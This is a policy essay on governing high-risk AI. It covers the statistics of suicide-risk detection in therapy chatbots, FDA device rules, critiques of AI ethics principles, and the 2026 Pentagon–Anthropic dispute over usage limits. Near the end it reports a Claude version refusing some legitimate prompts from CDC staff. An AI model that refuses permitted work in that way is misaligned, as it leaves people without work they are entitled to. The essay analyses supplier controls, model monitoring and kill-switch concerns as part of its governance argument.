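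Having 380 false alarms is tolerable if the chatbot responds to each by asking a direct question about suicide, but not if each one sends police to someone's door. A sensible design therefore uses more than one step. Suppose the low threshold triggers only a structured set of questions, and the answers correctly identify 95% of the at-risk users and clear 95% of the others. The company would then refer 1,382 at-risk users and 2,496 others to staff. This catches more at-risk users than the middle threshold did, with about a third as many alarms for staff. The gain assumes that the two steps fail independently, but someone determined to hide their intentions will probably get past both.

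A detector that scores single messages must be far more specific than one that judges a week of conversation. The 99% specificity above applies to a user over a whole week. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, someone who sent 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

The prevalence figure is also uncertain for the same reason. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were at risk, so a company needs a more specific detector or a correction for false positives to measure a rate of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. The 0.15% also counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who give only indirect ones.

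Published scores for real detectors can mislead too. Innolitics reports that Limbic's risk classifier had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 examples. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true, so it depends heavily on the proportion of at-risk cases in the test set. The middle detector in the table would score 0.94 on a test set that was half at-risk users and 0.21 on the million users above. A buyer would need the sensitivity, specificity and expected prevalence to know what 0.69 means for patients.

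After a system flags a conversation, someone must decide what a good response is. OpenAI had clinicians rate whether its model's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. A developer can still train a model to avoid plainly dangerous replies, but where clinicians disagree, what counts as "clinically appropriate" will partly depend on which clinicians the company asked.

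### Hand-over and supervision

Clinicians in the interview study said asking about suicidal thoughts "is not enough". They wanted a proper risk assessment, a safety plan and a guaranteed referral, and called these non-negotiable. Under the primary-care analogy, the tool's maker stays responsible for the user until someone else has taken over. Showing a hotline number does not meet that standard, because the maker cannot tell whether the user called.

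OpenAI has made hotlines easier to reach and sends some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. It also planned to let users add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). These measures can reach very large numbers of people, but none puts a clinician in charge of the user's care.

Supervised services such as Therabot and Limbic keep humans on the loop. During Therabot's trial, a classifier flagged possible crises, and staff also reviewed every message in near real time and stepped in when needed. At Limbic, clinicians review sessions and progress, receive safety alerts as they arise and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*.

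Reviewing every message is safer, but it removes much of the saving that makes AI therapy attractive. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can support many more patients because it is less limited by the supply of clinicians. Each clinician must then look after more people or spend less time on each. At the FDA meeting, a committee member asked how to stop companies from claiming to have a human in the loop while employing too few people. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors to step into risky conversations, replied that rules must require enough licensed staff for the number of users. A maximum number of patients per clinician would turn that requirement into an operational control.

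### Testing across groups and learning from incidents

An average can hide a failure in risk detection, as it can in target recognition. If 100 of the 1,500 at-risk users above do not write fluent English, the detector could miss 38 of them and still catch 90% of at-risk users overall. Detecting such a gap takes a lot of data. If the detector catches 54 of 60 at-risk conversations in a test of one group, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

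A user's diagnosis matters as well as their language and background. A clinician in the interview study warned that a therapy bot could worsen obsessive thinking in someone with undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder. Reassurance that comforts an anxious user may reinforce another user's compulsion or delusion. Developers therefore need test cases for conditions the product does not treat, because people with those conditions will use it anyway.

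Professional bodies have asked for safeguards beyond good average performance. The American Psychiatric Association's representative told the FDA meeting that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment. She called for diverse training data, standard labels, human oversight, restricted access for high-risk uses and strong monitoring after release. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for a public register of FDA-cleared digital mental-health tools so that clinicians and patients could identify them. *Copewell* (2026), a paper on a wellness-support system, cites the FAITA-MH assessment framework, which rates tools on credibility, user experience, user agency, equity, transparency and crisis management. These ratings can help buyers choose a tool, but only the underlying tests show whether a safeguard works.

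Incident reporting can identify problems that testing misses. For regulated devices, manufacturers must report certain adverse events and product problems to the FDA, while patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily. Reporting is unusually difficult for chatbots because a user who dies can look the same as one who loses interest, since both stop writing. A service can find out what happened if a clinician telephones absent patients, but the operator of an anonymous app usually has no way to do so.

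### The medical-device route

American law can require many of these controls, but only for medical devices. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Intended use means the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labelling, which the FDA can infer from what they say and how they design and distribute the product.

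The FDA then places the device in one of three classes according to risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. Others can follow one of three routes:

- 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that a low- or moderate-risk device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market.
- De Novo classification, for a low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor.
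- Premarket approval, for a high-risk device, which requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness.

A new kind of moderate-risk therapy software would probably take the De Novo route and have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. These can cover clinical data, software testing and labels. Trials usually need a convincing sham product for comparison, because many people in mental-health studies improve on a placebo. If the software will keep changing, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates so that the maker does not have to file a new application for each one.

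By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices. None used AI, and most required a prescription. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in late September 2026, none of them a mental-health chatbot.

### The November 2025 meeting and what followed

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a product, built on a large language model, that treats adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy. The patient in the example has repeatedly refused to see a therapist and would use the chatbot alone at home.

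The committee saw benefits in the therapy chatbot, especially for people in rural areas, and suggested safeguards close to ordinary clinical practice. A clinician should examine the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes, and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsen. The chatbot could have a single-tap button for further help and automatic reminders of its purpose and limits. Its label should say that it is not a human therapist, warn against overuse and explain how its makers tested it. Members wanted trials to count missed safety events and to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, since almost any attention can look effective when compared with no treatment.

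The FDA then changed the example step by step, and members became more worried each time. It first made the product available without a prescription, then had it diagnose depression by itself, and finally had it diagnose and treat several conditions. Members said current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. For children and adolescents, they wanted large specialist trials and continuous clinician oversight. Their advice set no binding requirements.

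On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not settle which software counts as a device, and that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

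The second development put Limbic's Unpacked into use through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which it joined in 2026 without FDA authorisation. Under TEMPO, the FDA can choose not to enforce certain requirements for devices used in a Medicare payment programme, including devices for depression or anxiety. In exchange, manufacturers must collect and report data on how their devices perform, as the FDA explained when it announced the first participant. Harper said Limbic submitted over 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies.

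TEMPO is a fair test of the clinical approach because Unpacked combines a narrow scope, automated checks and licensed supervisors. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen had warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and TEMPO follows that order. The exclusions and supervision reduce that risk for patients in the pilot, but they also mean that good results would provide little evidence about an unsupervised chatbot used by people in crisis.

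### Wellness products and general assistants

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health use one that the FDA does not review as a medical device. The law excludes software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises. A maker that advertises help with "stress" may therefore avoid review, while one that advertises treatment for depression needs it, even if the two chatbots give similar replies. General assistants usually avoid review too, because their makers do not claim to treat illness. The committee's chair said at the start of the November meeting that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools.

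Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the support app Ash, defended the wellness category at the meeting, arguing that well-designed products can help people at low risk and that existing rules deal with the main dangers. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied in effect that the distinction fails in practice, because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection is hard to answer with a label, because a product's stated purpose does not change with the user's condition.

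The boundary also gives companies an incentive to promise less. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot once available in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute this partly to the agency's uncertainty about how to regulate it and partly to competition from language-model products that never sought approval. Unpacked gives every patient a supervising clinician and excludes people with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT receives messages from over a million such people a week, but needs neither safeguard to stay on the market as a general assistant.

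## The case that principles without sanctions change little

The Pentagon's senior review doesn't cover software that proposes targets, and the FDA usually doesn't review general-purpose AI assistants. Critics of principle-based governance see such gaps as normal in AI. They expect organisations to drop a principle once it becomes burdensome to follow if they face no penalty for breaking it.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

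The most careful version of this criticism compares AI with medicine, where ethical principles have had real influence. AI ethics has converged on principles much like the four used in medical ethics, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns against expecting the same results. He reasons that principles took hold in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

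- A common aim and a duty to the patient. Doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of someone who depends on them. Companies and their employees owe theirs mainly to shareholders.
- A professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession has since revised its standards as abuses and new treatments exposed their faults.
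- Proven methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents from earlier cases turn "respect autonomy" into consent rules that a hospital ward can follow.
- Legal and professional accountability. Patients can sue for malpractice, and a doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer whom a professional association expels can usually carry on working.

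This comparison supports the modest claim in Mittelstadt's title better than it supports the claim that principles do nothing. AI developers could acquire all four, and he suggests starting with licences for people who build high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. His history of medicine also counts against the harsher claim. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Medicine already had codes when these abuses happened, but the new principles gave people terms for condemning practices that the older tradition had tolerated.

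AI principles could serve the same purpose. A member of Congress can ask why a system that was supposed to be "traceable" left no record of a strike. But the wording of a principle limits such questions, as the Defense Department's omission of "outcomes" shows. The member also needs to know that something went wrong, which is difficult when the records are secret.

Mittelstadt also objects that words such as "fairness" are essentially contested, meaning that reasonable people interpret them in conflicting ways because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. Agreement on the word can then hide disagreement about what to do. Defenders reply that a principle has to be abstract for rivals to accept it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, cites a description of the approach as a framework on which different theorists can partly agree. In 2021,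 NATO's members agreed on "accountability", though they probably would not have agreed on how many proposed targets one officer may approve in an hour. A year later they had a review board to help work out what accountability requires. Mittelstadt answers that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the requirements people later derive from it, so the board would have to defend any limit on approvals on its own merits.

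### Where licensing boards and commanders lose their reach

Therapists and military officers belong to old professions that have most of what Mittelstadt finds missing in AI development. Licensing boards can suspend therapists. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. These institutions were built to discipline people, and they apply only indirectly to software and its makers.

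Suppose a therapist recommends a chatbot to a patient, and its risk detector misses a suicide plan because an engineer set the threshold too high. A licensing board could ask whether the therapist chose the tool carefully and read its alerts, but it couldn't revoke the engineer's licence because the engineer's job doesn't require one. A board has authority over a service like Unpacked to the extent that licensed clinicians supervise it, but there may be no licensed person involved when someone confides in ChatGPT on their own.

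*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries, which would fill part of this gap. The idea suits mental-health support, where users depend on advice they are badly placed to judge. A company with a duty of loyalty would have to put a user's need to log off ahead of its interest in frequent use.

Command responsibility is a poorer fit. The doctrine concerns crimes, and an officer who approves a strike on a farmer whom a program has mislabelled may have made an honest mistake. The program isn't a subordinate whom anyone can punish, and the supplier's engineers are normally outside the chain of command. A commander who knowingly used unreliable software might have to answer for that decision, but the people who made it unreliable would answer to the commander only through a contract. A fiduciary duty wouldn't help the farmer either, because he is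 nobody's client. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to take care to spare him, but that duty is weaker than the loyalty a doctor owes a patient.

In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists the "supply chain metaphor" and limited "power to act" among four common barriers to responsible practice. Both are easy to find in military and mental-health systems. One firm may collect the images, another train the model and a third build the operator's display, and each can regard the final error as another firm's responsibility.

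### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless because organisations can define them to suit plans they have already made. He points out that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as "sustainability". He calls the principles isolated because developers learn and work in places that give ethics little attention, so a document about a product leaves the culture around it unchanged. He also calls them toothless because nobody is penalised for breaking them. When Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI projects, the council had no power to veto any of them.

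The first and last of these charges are in tension, because if a principle meant nothing, no one could tell when to impose a penalty for breaking it. But courts regularly enforce vague standards. "Reasonable care" is no more precise than "appropriate levels of judgment", but judges have applied it to so many cases that surgeons have a fair idea of what it requires. A vague principle can acquire meaning once someone has the authority to rule on cases and has to give reasons. The lack of such a person is therefore a more basic problem than the vagueness.

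The charge that AI principles are isolated rests on evidence about technology firms and university courses, including a study of 12 Australian curricula. It applies better to suppliers than to clinics or armed forces, which train their people in the law of war. Some defenders also see principles as a way to change a culture. For example, a doctor who believes in patient autonomy will check that a patient has understood the consent form, while one who thinks "doctor knows best" may only collect the signature.

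Munn's last argument is that principles are harmful as well as useless, because they take money and expertise away from better work. This is his weakest argument, because he doesn't measure the spending and much of the work he prefers puts familiar principles into practice. He recommends audits, datasheets that record how developers collected their data, and model cards that report how well a model performs for different groups, all of which a team committed to transparency and fairness would want.

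Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, focuses on enforcement. He compared 21 sets of guidelines (the 2020 journal version covers 22) and found that accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17. Engineers also have, or think they have, technical fixes for all three. Munn objects that no fix can settle what is fair. The target-recognition example partly supports him, since a developer can test a model against a 2% ceiling on false alarms but can't prove mathematically that a ceiling is fairer than equal error rates.

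Hagendorff finds that violating ethical principles carries only weak penalties, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of a membership. He explains this with a sociological theory in which each part of society makes decisions by its own standard. Businesses decide by profit, so outside moral appeals have little influence on them. An apparent exception is Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's Maven project after its employees protested. Hagendorff answers that the company may have been protecting its reputation, which is also an economic motive. That may be true, but a theory becomes very hard to refute if every counterexample can be redescribed this way. The protest did show that employees can put pressure on a supplier, although the Pentagon continued Maven without Google.

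### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Ethics washing means adopting principles to look responsible, often to forestall regulation. Hagendorff thinks companies use ethics guidelines to suggest to legislators that they can govern themselves. Munn cites a member of the European Commission's expert group who called the group's guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague".

The charge of ethics washing makes one claim about companies' motives and another about effects. Motives are hard to prove without internal documents. The claim about effects is that laws would have come sooner, or been stricter, if companies had published no principles. Europe is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, because principles did not prevent a law there, although they may have delayed or softened it. According to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), early work on fairness,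 accountability and transparency informed the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the EU AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches principles to provisions of that act, which requires, for example, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Even *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which repeats the warning about ethics washing, accepts that self-regulatory principles can inspire lawmakers.

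OpenAI's public writing rarely mentions ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used the word most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title included it. In 2024, the company's articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times.

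Wilfley and colleagues see the debate as narrowing and connect this with ethics washing. Yet a company that wanted to use ethics for show would presumably mention it more often. Word counts can't establish whether companies also use "safety" for show or use it to refer to something an inspector can test, such as a crisis protocol.

Principles can also stop influencing decisions in an organisation that adopted them sincerely. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases in which reviewers keep their posts and procedures but lose influence as competition grows. Deadlines leave them less time, their advice is not binding, and responsibility is spread over so many departments that no one has to act on a warning. Military competition could have the same effect.

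Frimpong bases the idea on public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, all of which had already had public disputes over oversight. The idea is therefore a plausible description of how review fails, but these cases are weak evidence of how often it does. The distinction still matters for the choice of remedy, because an insincere company needs outside pressure, whereas a sincere one under pressure might benefit from giving its reviewers the power to delay a launch.

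### When principles conflict

An army might have to choose between two recognition models with the same rate of false alarms. The first finds 80 of 100 launchers and shows which features of an image led it to flag each one. The second finds 95 but gives no explanation. Of the Defense Department's five principles, "traceable" favours the first model and "reliable" favours the second, and the principles include no rule for choosing between them. A chatbot company has a similar problem when a suicidal adult asks it not to contact anyone, because respect for autonomy and protection from harm call for different responses.

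Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, find that official guidance leaves conflicts between principles to practitioners who may have no training in ethics. The Defense Department's Pathway doesn't help the department's offices resolve these conflicts. The department's Defense Innovation Unit asks project teams whether they have clearly defined their tasks, but doesn't explain what counts as a good answer. An Australian method makes a named person accountable for each ethical risk, but doesn't show how to derive a requirement from a principle.

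Choices that look administrative can also settle moral questions. Blanchard and colleagues identify five: how to divide up a system's life cycle, whom to consult, what accountability should achieve, how to audit, and what to disclose. For instance, an audit before deployment is better at making a system comply with the principles, while a report afterwards does more for public trust. Auditors who use only numerical measures may never notice that two principles conflict.

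This research, funded by the British Ministry of Defence, aims to improve principles, which it compares to those in a constitution. A companion paper, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024), proposes that an independent ethics board, with members from several affected groups, should interpret the principles for high-risk systems. Medicine's principles also conflict, and its ethics committees do similar work. Such a board would supply the missing judge if the ministry had to follow its rulings. Otherwise, it could end up like Google's council.

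*(No) Separation of Concerns* proposes going beyond principles to full moral theories, such as utilitarianism. A theory can rank the options. A utilitarian, for example, would choose the recognition model with the better overall consequences. But people who reject the theory will reject its ranking, so this approach loses the broad agreement that made principles attractive.

### Doubts about the gap itself

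Most of these arguments assume a gap between principles and practice that someone should close. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think the gap metaphor is misleading because it suggests two separate, fixed things with a straight route from one to the other. In three start-ups that were revising their principles, they found that principles and practices shaped each other and changed over time.

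That is a believable account of a small organisation working out what it values. It applies less easily to a defence ministry that adopted a fixed text in 2020, or to a user who relied on a company's promise. If a company rewrites its principles whenever its practice changes, the two will always match, but the principles won't constrain what the company does.

Other researchers worry about how organisations close the gap between principles and practice. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* describes long-term fieldwork with a Finnish AI ethics start-up, in which ethnographers considered how the meaning of "transparency" had narrowed. The word once meant that companies opened their records and accounts to outsiders, but it now means explaining how a model reaches a decision. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank object to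 demanding clear ethical rules mainly to speed up adoption or create trust. Their objection applies directly to the Pentagon's argument that well-tested weapons will be adopted faster. An army can meet every requirement for a targeting system without asking whether it should use one.

A third group of researchers expects the tension to last. Jafari and colleagues treat the pull between gaining value from AI and using it responsibly as a paradox that organisations can manage but never resolve. They offer a formal proof. For a single technology, their measure of risk comes to

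R = r × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × …

where r is the risk without safeguards and each m is the share that one safeguard removes. Two safeguards that each remove half the risk leave a quarter of it. Risk reaches zero only if a safeguard is perfect or the organisation deploys nothing, and deploying nothing gives up all the value. So no arrangement offers the most value and the least risk at once.

The conclusion follows, but the same is true of a car's speed and safety, so it doesn't show that AI presents more than an ordinary trade-off. Jafari and colleagues also claim that organisations that try to optimise the balance make the tension worse, but that result comes from an equation they set up so that tension can only rise. Their practical advice to strike different balances in different places holds up better. A navy, for example, can let a ship's defences fire automatically at missiles but require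 approval for strikes ashore. Even if the tension is permanent, rules can still carry penalties, as speed limits do.

### What would prove the critics wrong

Some of these criticisms are conceptual. No experiment could refute the points that "fairness" has more than one meaning and that principles sometimes conflict. But the claim that principles therefore change little is empirical, as are most of the other criticisms.

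| Criticism | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Principles have no effect without sanctions | Among similar organisations that face no penalties, those that adopt principles go on to install more working controls |
| Principles are too vague to guide anyone | Separate teams, given the same principle and the same system, write much the same requirements |
| Principles crowd out better work | Organisations that put more effort into principles also spend more on testing and audits |
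| Ethics washing delays regulation | Legislatures act as early and as strictly where industry has published principles as where it has not |
| Competition suppresses ethical review | Reviewers stop or delay launches just as often when a rival is about to release a product |
| AI needs what medicine has | Principles change conduct in another field that has no licences or fiduciary duties |

The first test matters most but is hard to run fairly, because organisations that adopt principles may have been more careful to begin with. A better comparison would follow the same organisations before and after adoption. Munn and Hagendorff both rely on a smaller experiment, in which a code of ethics made no measurable difference to how software developers said they would handle dilemmas. The experiment tested only whether reading a code changes individuals' answers, so it doesn't show whether organisations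 that adopt one build different systems.

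## The case for lawful command authority over suppliers' limits

The current US administration holds that the law and the chain of command already restrain the armed forces, whereas many critics of AI principles want someone outside an organisation to have the power to stop it. Commanders who order an unlawful strike can face a court martial. Their superiors answer to a civilian secretary and an elected president, and Congress controls military funding. On this view, extra ethical limits make it less clear who is responsible and slow the country down in a race it must win. Private suppliers have an especially weak claim to set such limits, because voters did not choose their executives and they are not held accountable for a lost battle.

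The argument is most persuasive in an emergency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had described an arrangement in December 2025 under which officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with four minutes before a drone attack does not have time to call a supplier. The argument is weaker against a limit fixed in advance, because a commander can plan around it, as with the range of a missile.

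### Speed and "Responsible AI" in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Staff must treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning some mismatch between a model's behaviour and what people want from it.

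Most of the strategy's specific measures aim to reduce delay. The Chief Digital and AI Office must track how quickly seven leading projects deploy their systems. It must also get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must make meeting that deadline a primary criterion when choosing a model. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". The strategy does not require a count of wrong outputs, although an accurate measure of mission impact would have to include them.

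These rules suit some of the seven projects better than others. GenAI.mil offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel, and a new model that drafts a poor memo does little damage. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). If a targeting unit needs six weeks to test a new model but has to deploy it within 30 days, it must either cut the test short or miss the deadline. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where staff must remove "blockers". Directive 3000.09's testing rules are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them unless Congress puts them into law, as the Senate's defence bill would do for some of them.

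The department's 2020 principles described what it expected of itself, but the strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" mostly describes what it expects of suppliers. It expects models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave acquisition officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He did not repeal the five principles, but he ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

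Suppliers' safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The episode supports adapting safeguards to the customer, a smaller step than banning all supplier limits.

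### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, extended this approach to the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national-security role. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available without delay.
- Adaptation: they draw on commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission requires.
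- Assurance: they test systems and make sure that these are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company may be able to prevent the use of a system, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability: they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

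The assurance pillar includes a real operational control, because an inspector can check whether a supplier is able to switch off or change a deployed model. The accountability pillar, by contrast, makes commanders responsible without specifying what records they must keep or who will examine them. The memorandum also has a clause, standard in presidential orders, that gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

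As far as the law permits, the memorandum requires agencies to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the four pillars. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

Many people read the penalty as a response to Anthropic, but the memorandum never mentions usage policies. If a company's contract forbids one use of a model but the company has no technical means of stopping it, the company does not obviously have the "capability to prevent use". Government lawyers could argue that a right to sue is one. The January strategy rejects such contract terms outright, which settles the matter for the Pentagon, but intelligence agencies may have more room to accept them.

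### Limits that the user cannot lift

Supporters of supplier limits reply that the military can waive or rewrite its own rules but needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. The table compares four kinds of limit on how a force uses a model.

| Limit | Who can change or waive it | How a failure might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Investigations, leaks or court cases |
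| Department policy, such as Directive 3000.09 | The department | Internal review and reports to Congress |
| Usage policy in a contract | The supplier and the department together | The department discloses it, or someone leaks it |
| Refusal trained into the model | The supplier, by training a new version | Testers request the forbidden task and the model complies |

A usage policy is one of the few limits that the user does not control alone, but the supplier may be unable to enforce it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the department used Claude. The government version of the model recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The policy was therefore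 closer to a specific promise by the department than to a software lock, but it still gave the department's lawyers a reason to object to a forbidden use and gave anyone who leaked evidence of one a clear breach to cite.

The other argument for supplier limits is that the department's own lawyers usually decide what "lawful" means before anyone outside hears of the operation, and the law may be out of date. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for a million phones. If an analyst needs an hour to study each phone, studying them all would take one person about 500 working years, so most owners are safe from scrutiny. A model might do it in days. The purchase would still be lawful, but the shortage of analysts would no longer protect anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued to the department that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI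 makes possible.

The argument about weapons is different because it concerns whether the model works. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Manufacturers often warn customers about unsuitable uses of a product, and they usually know more than the buyer about how it fails. The administration's best reply is that a commander may knowingly run an engine beyond its rated temperature to save a crew. That reply holds only if the commander knows the risk, and with a language model that knowledge may depend on the supplier's warning or on tests that the strategy is meant to speed up.

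Supplier limits have their own legitimacy problem, because a company can loosen them to win a contract as easily as it can keep them on principle. By January 2026, Anthropic already permitted the Pentagon to use its models in ways it denied to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk.

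In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Another disagreement followed the American operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, raising doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal ruling. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to that use.

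Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's term. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

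Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

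The formal finding came on 3 March and reached Anthropic the next day. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. One, a 2010 provision that is now section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The other, the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, assigns challenges to its use to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

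In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Government lawyers had argued that the department would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise, because the restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as a reason the risk had grown.

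The technical evidence also damaged the government's case. Michael had warned of backdoors and that the company could disable its model during a war. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The department and cloud providers also tested each new version before anyone could use it in operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only specific reason was distrust of Anthropic.

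Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the command-authority view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

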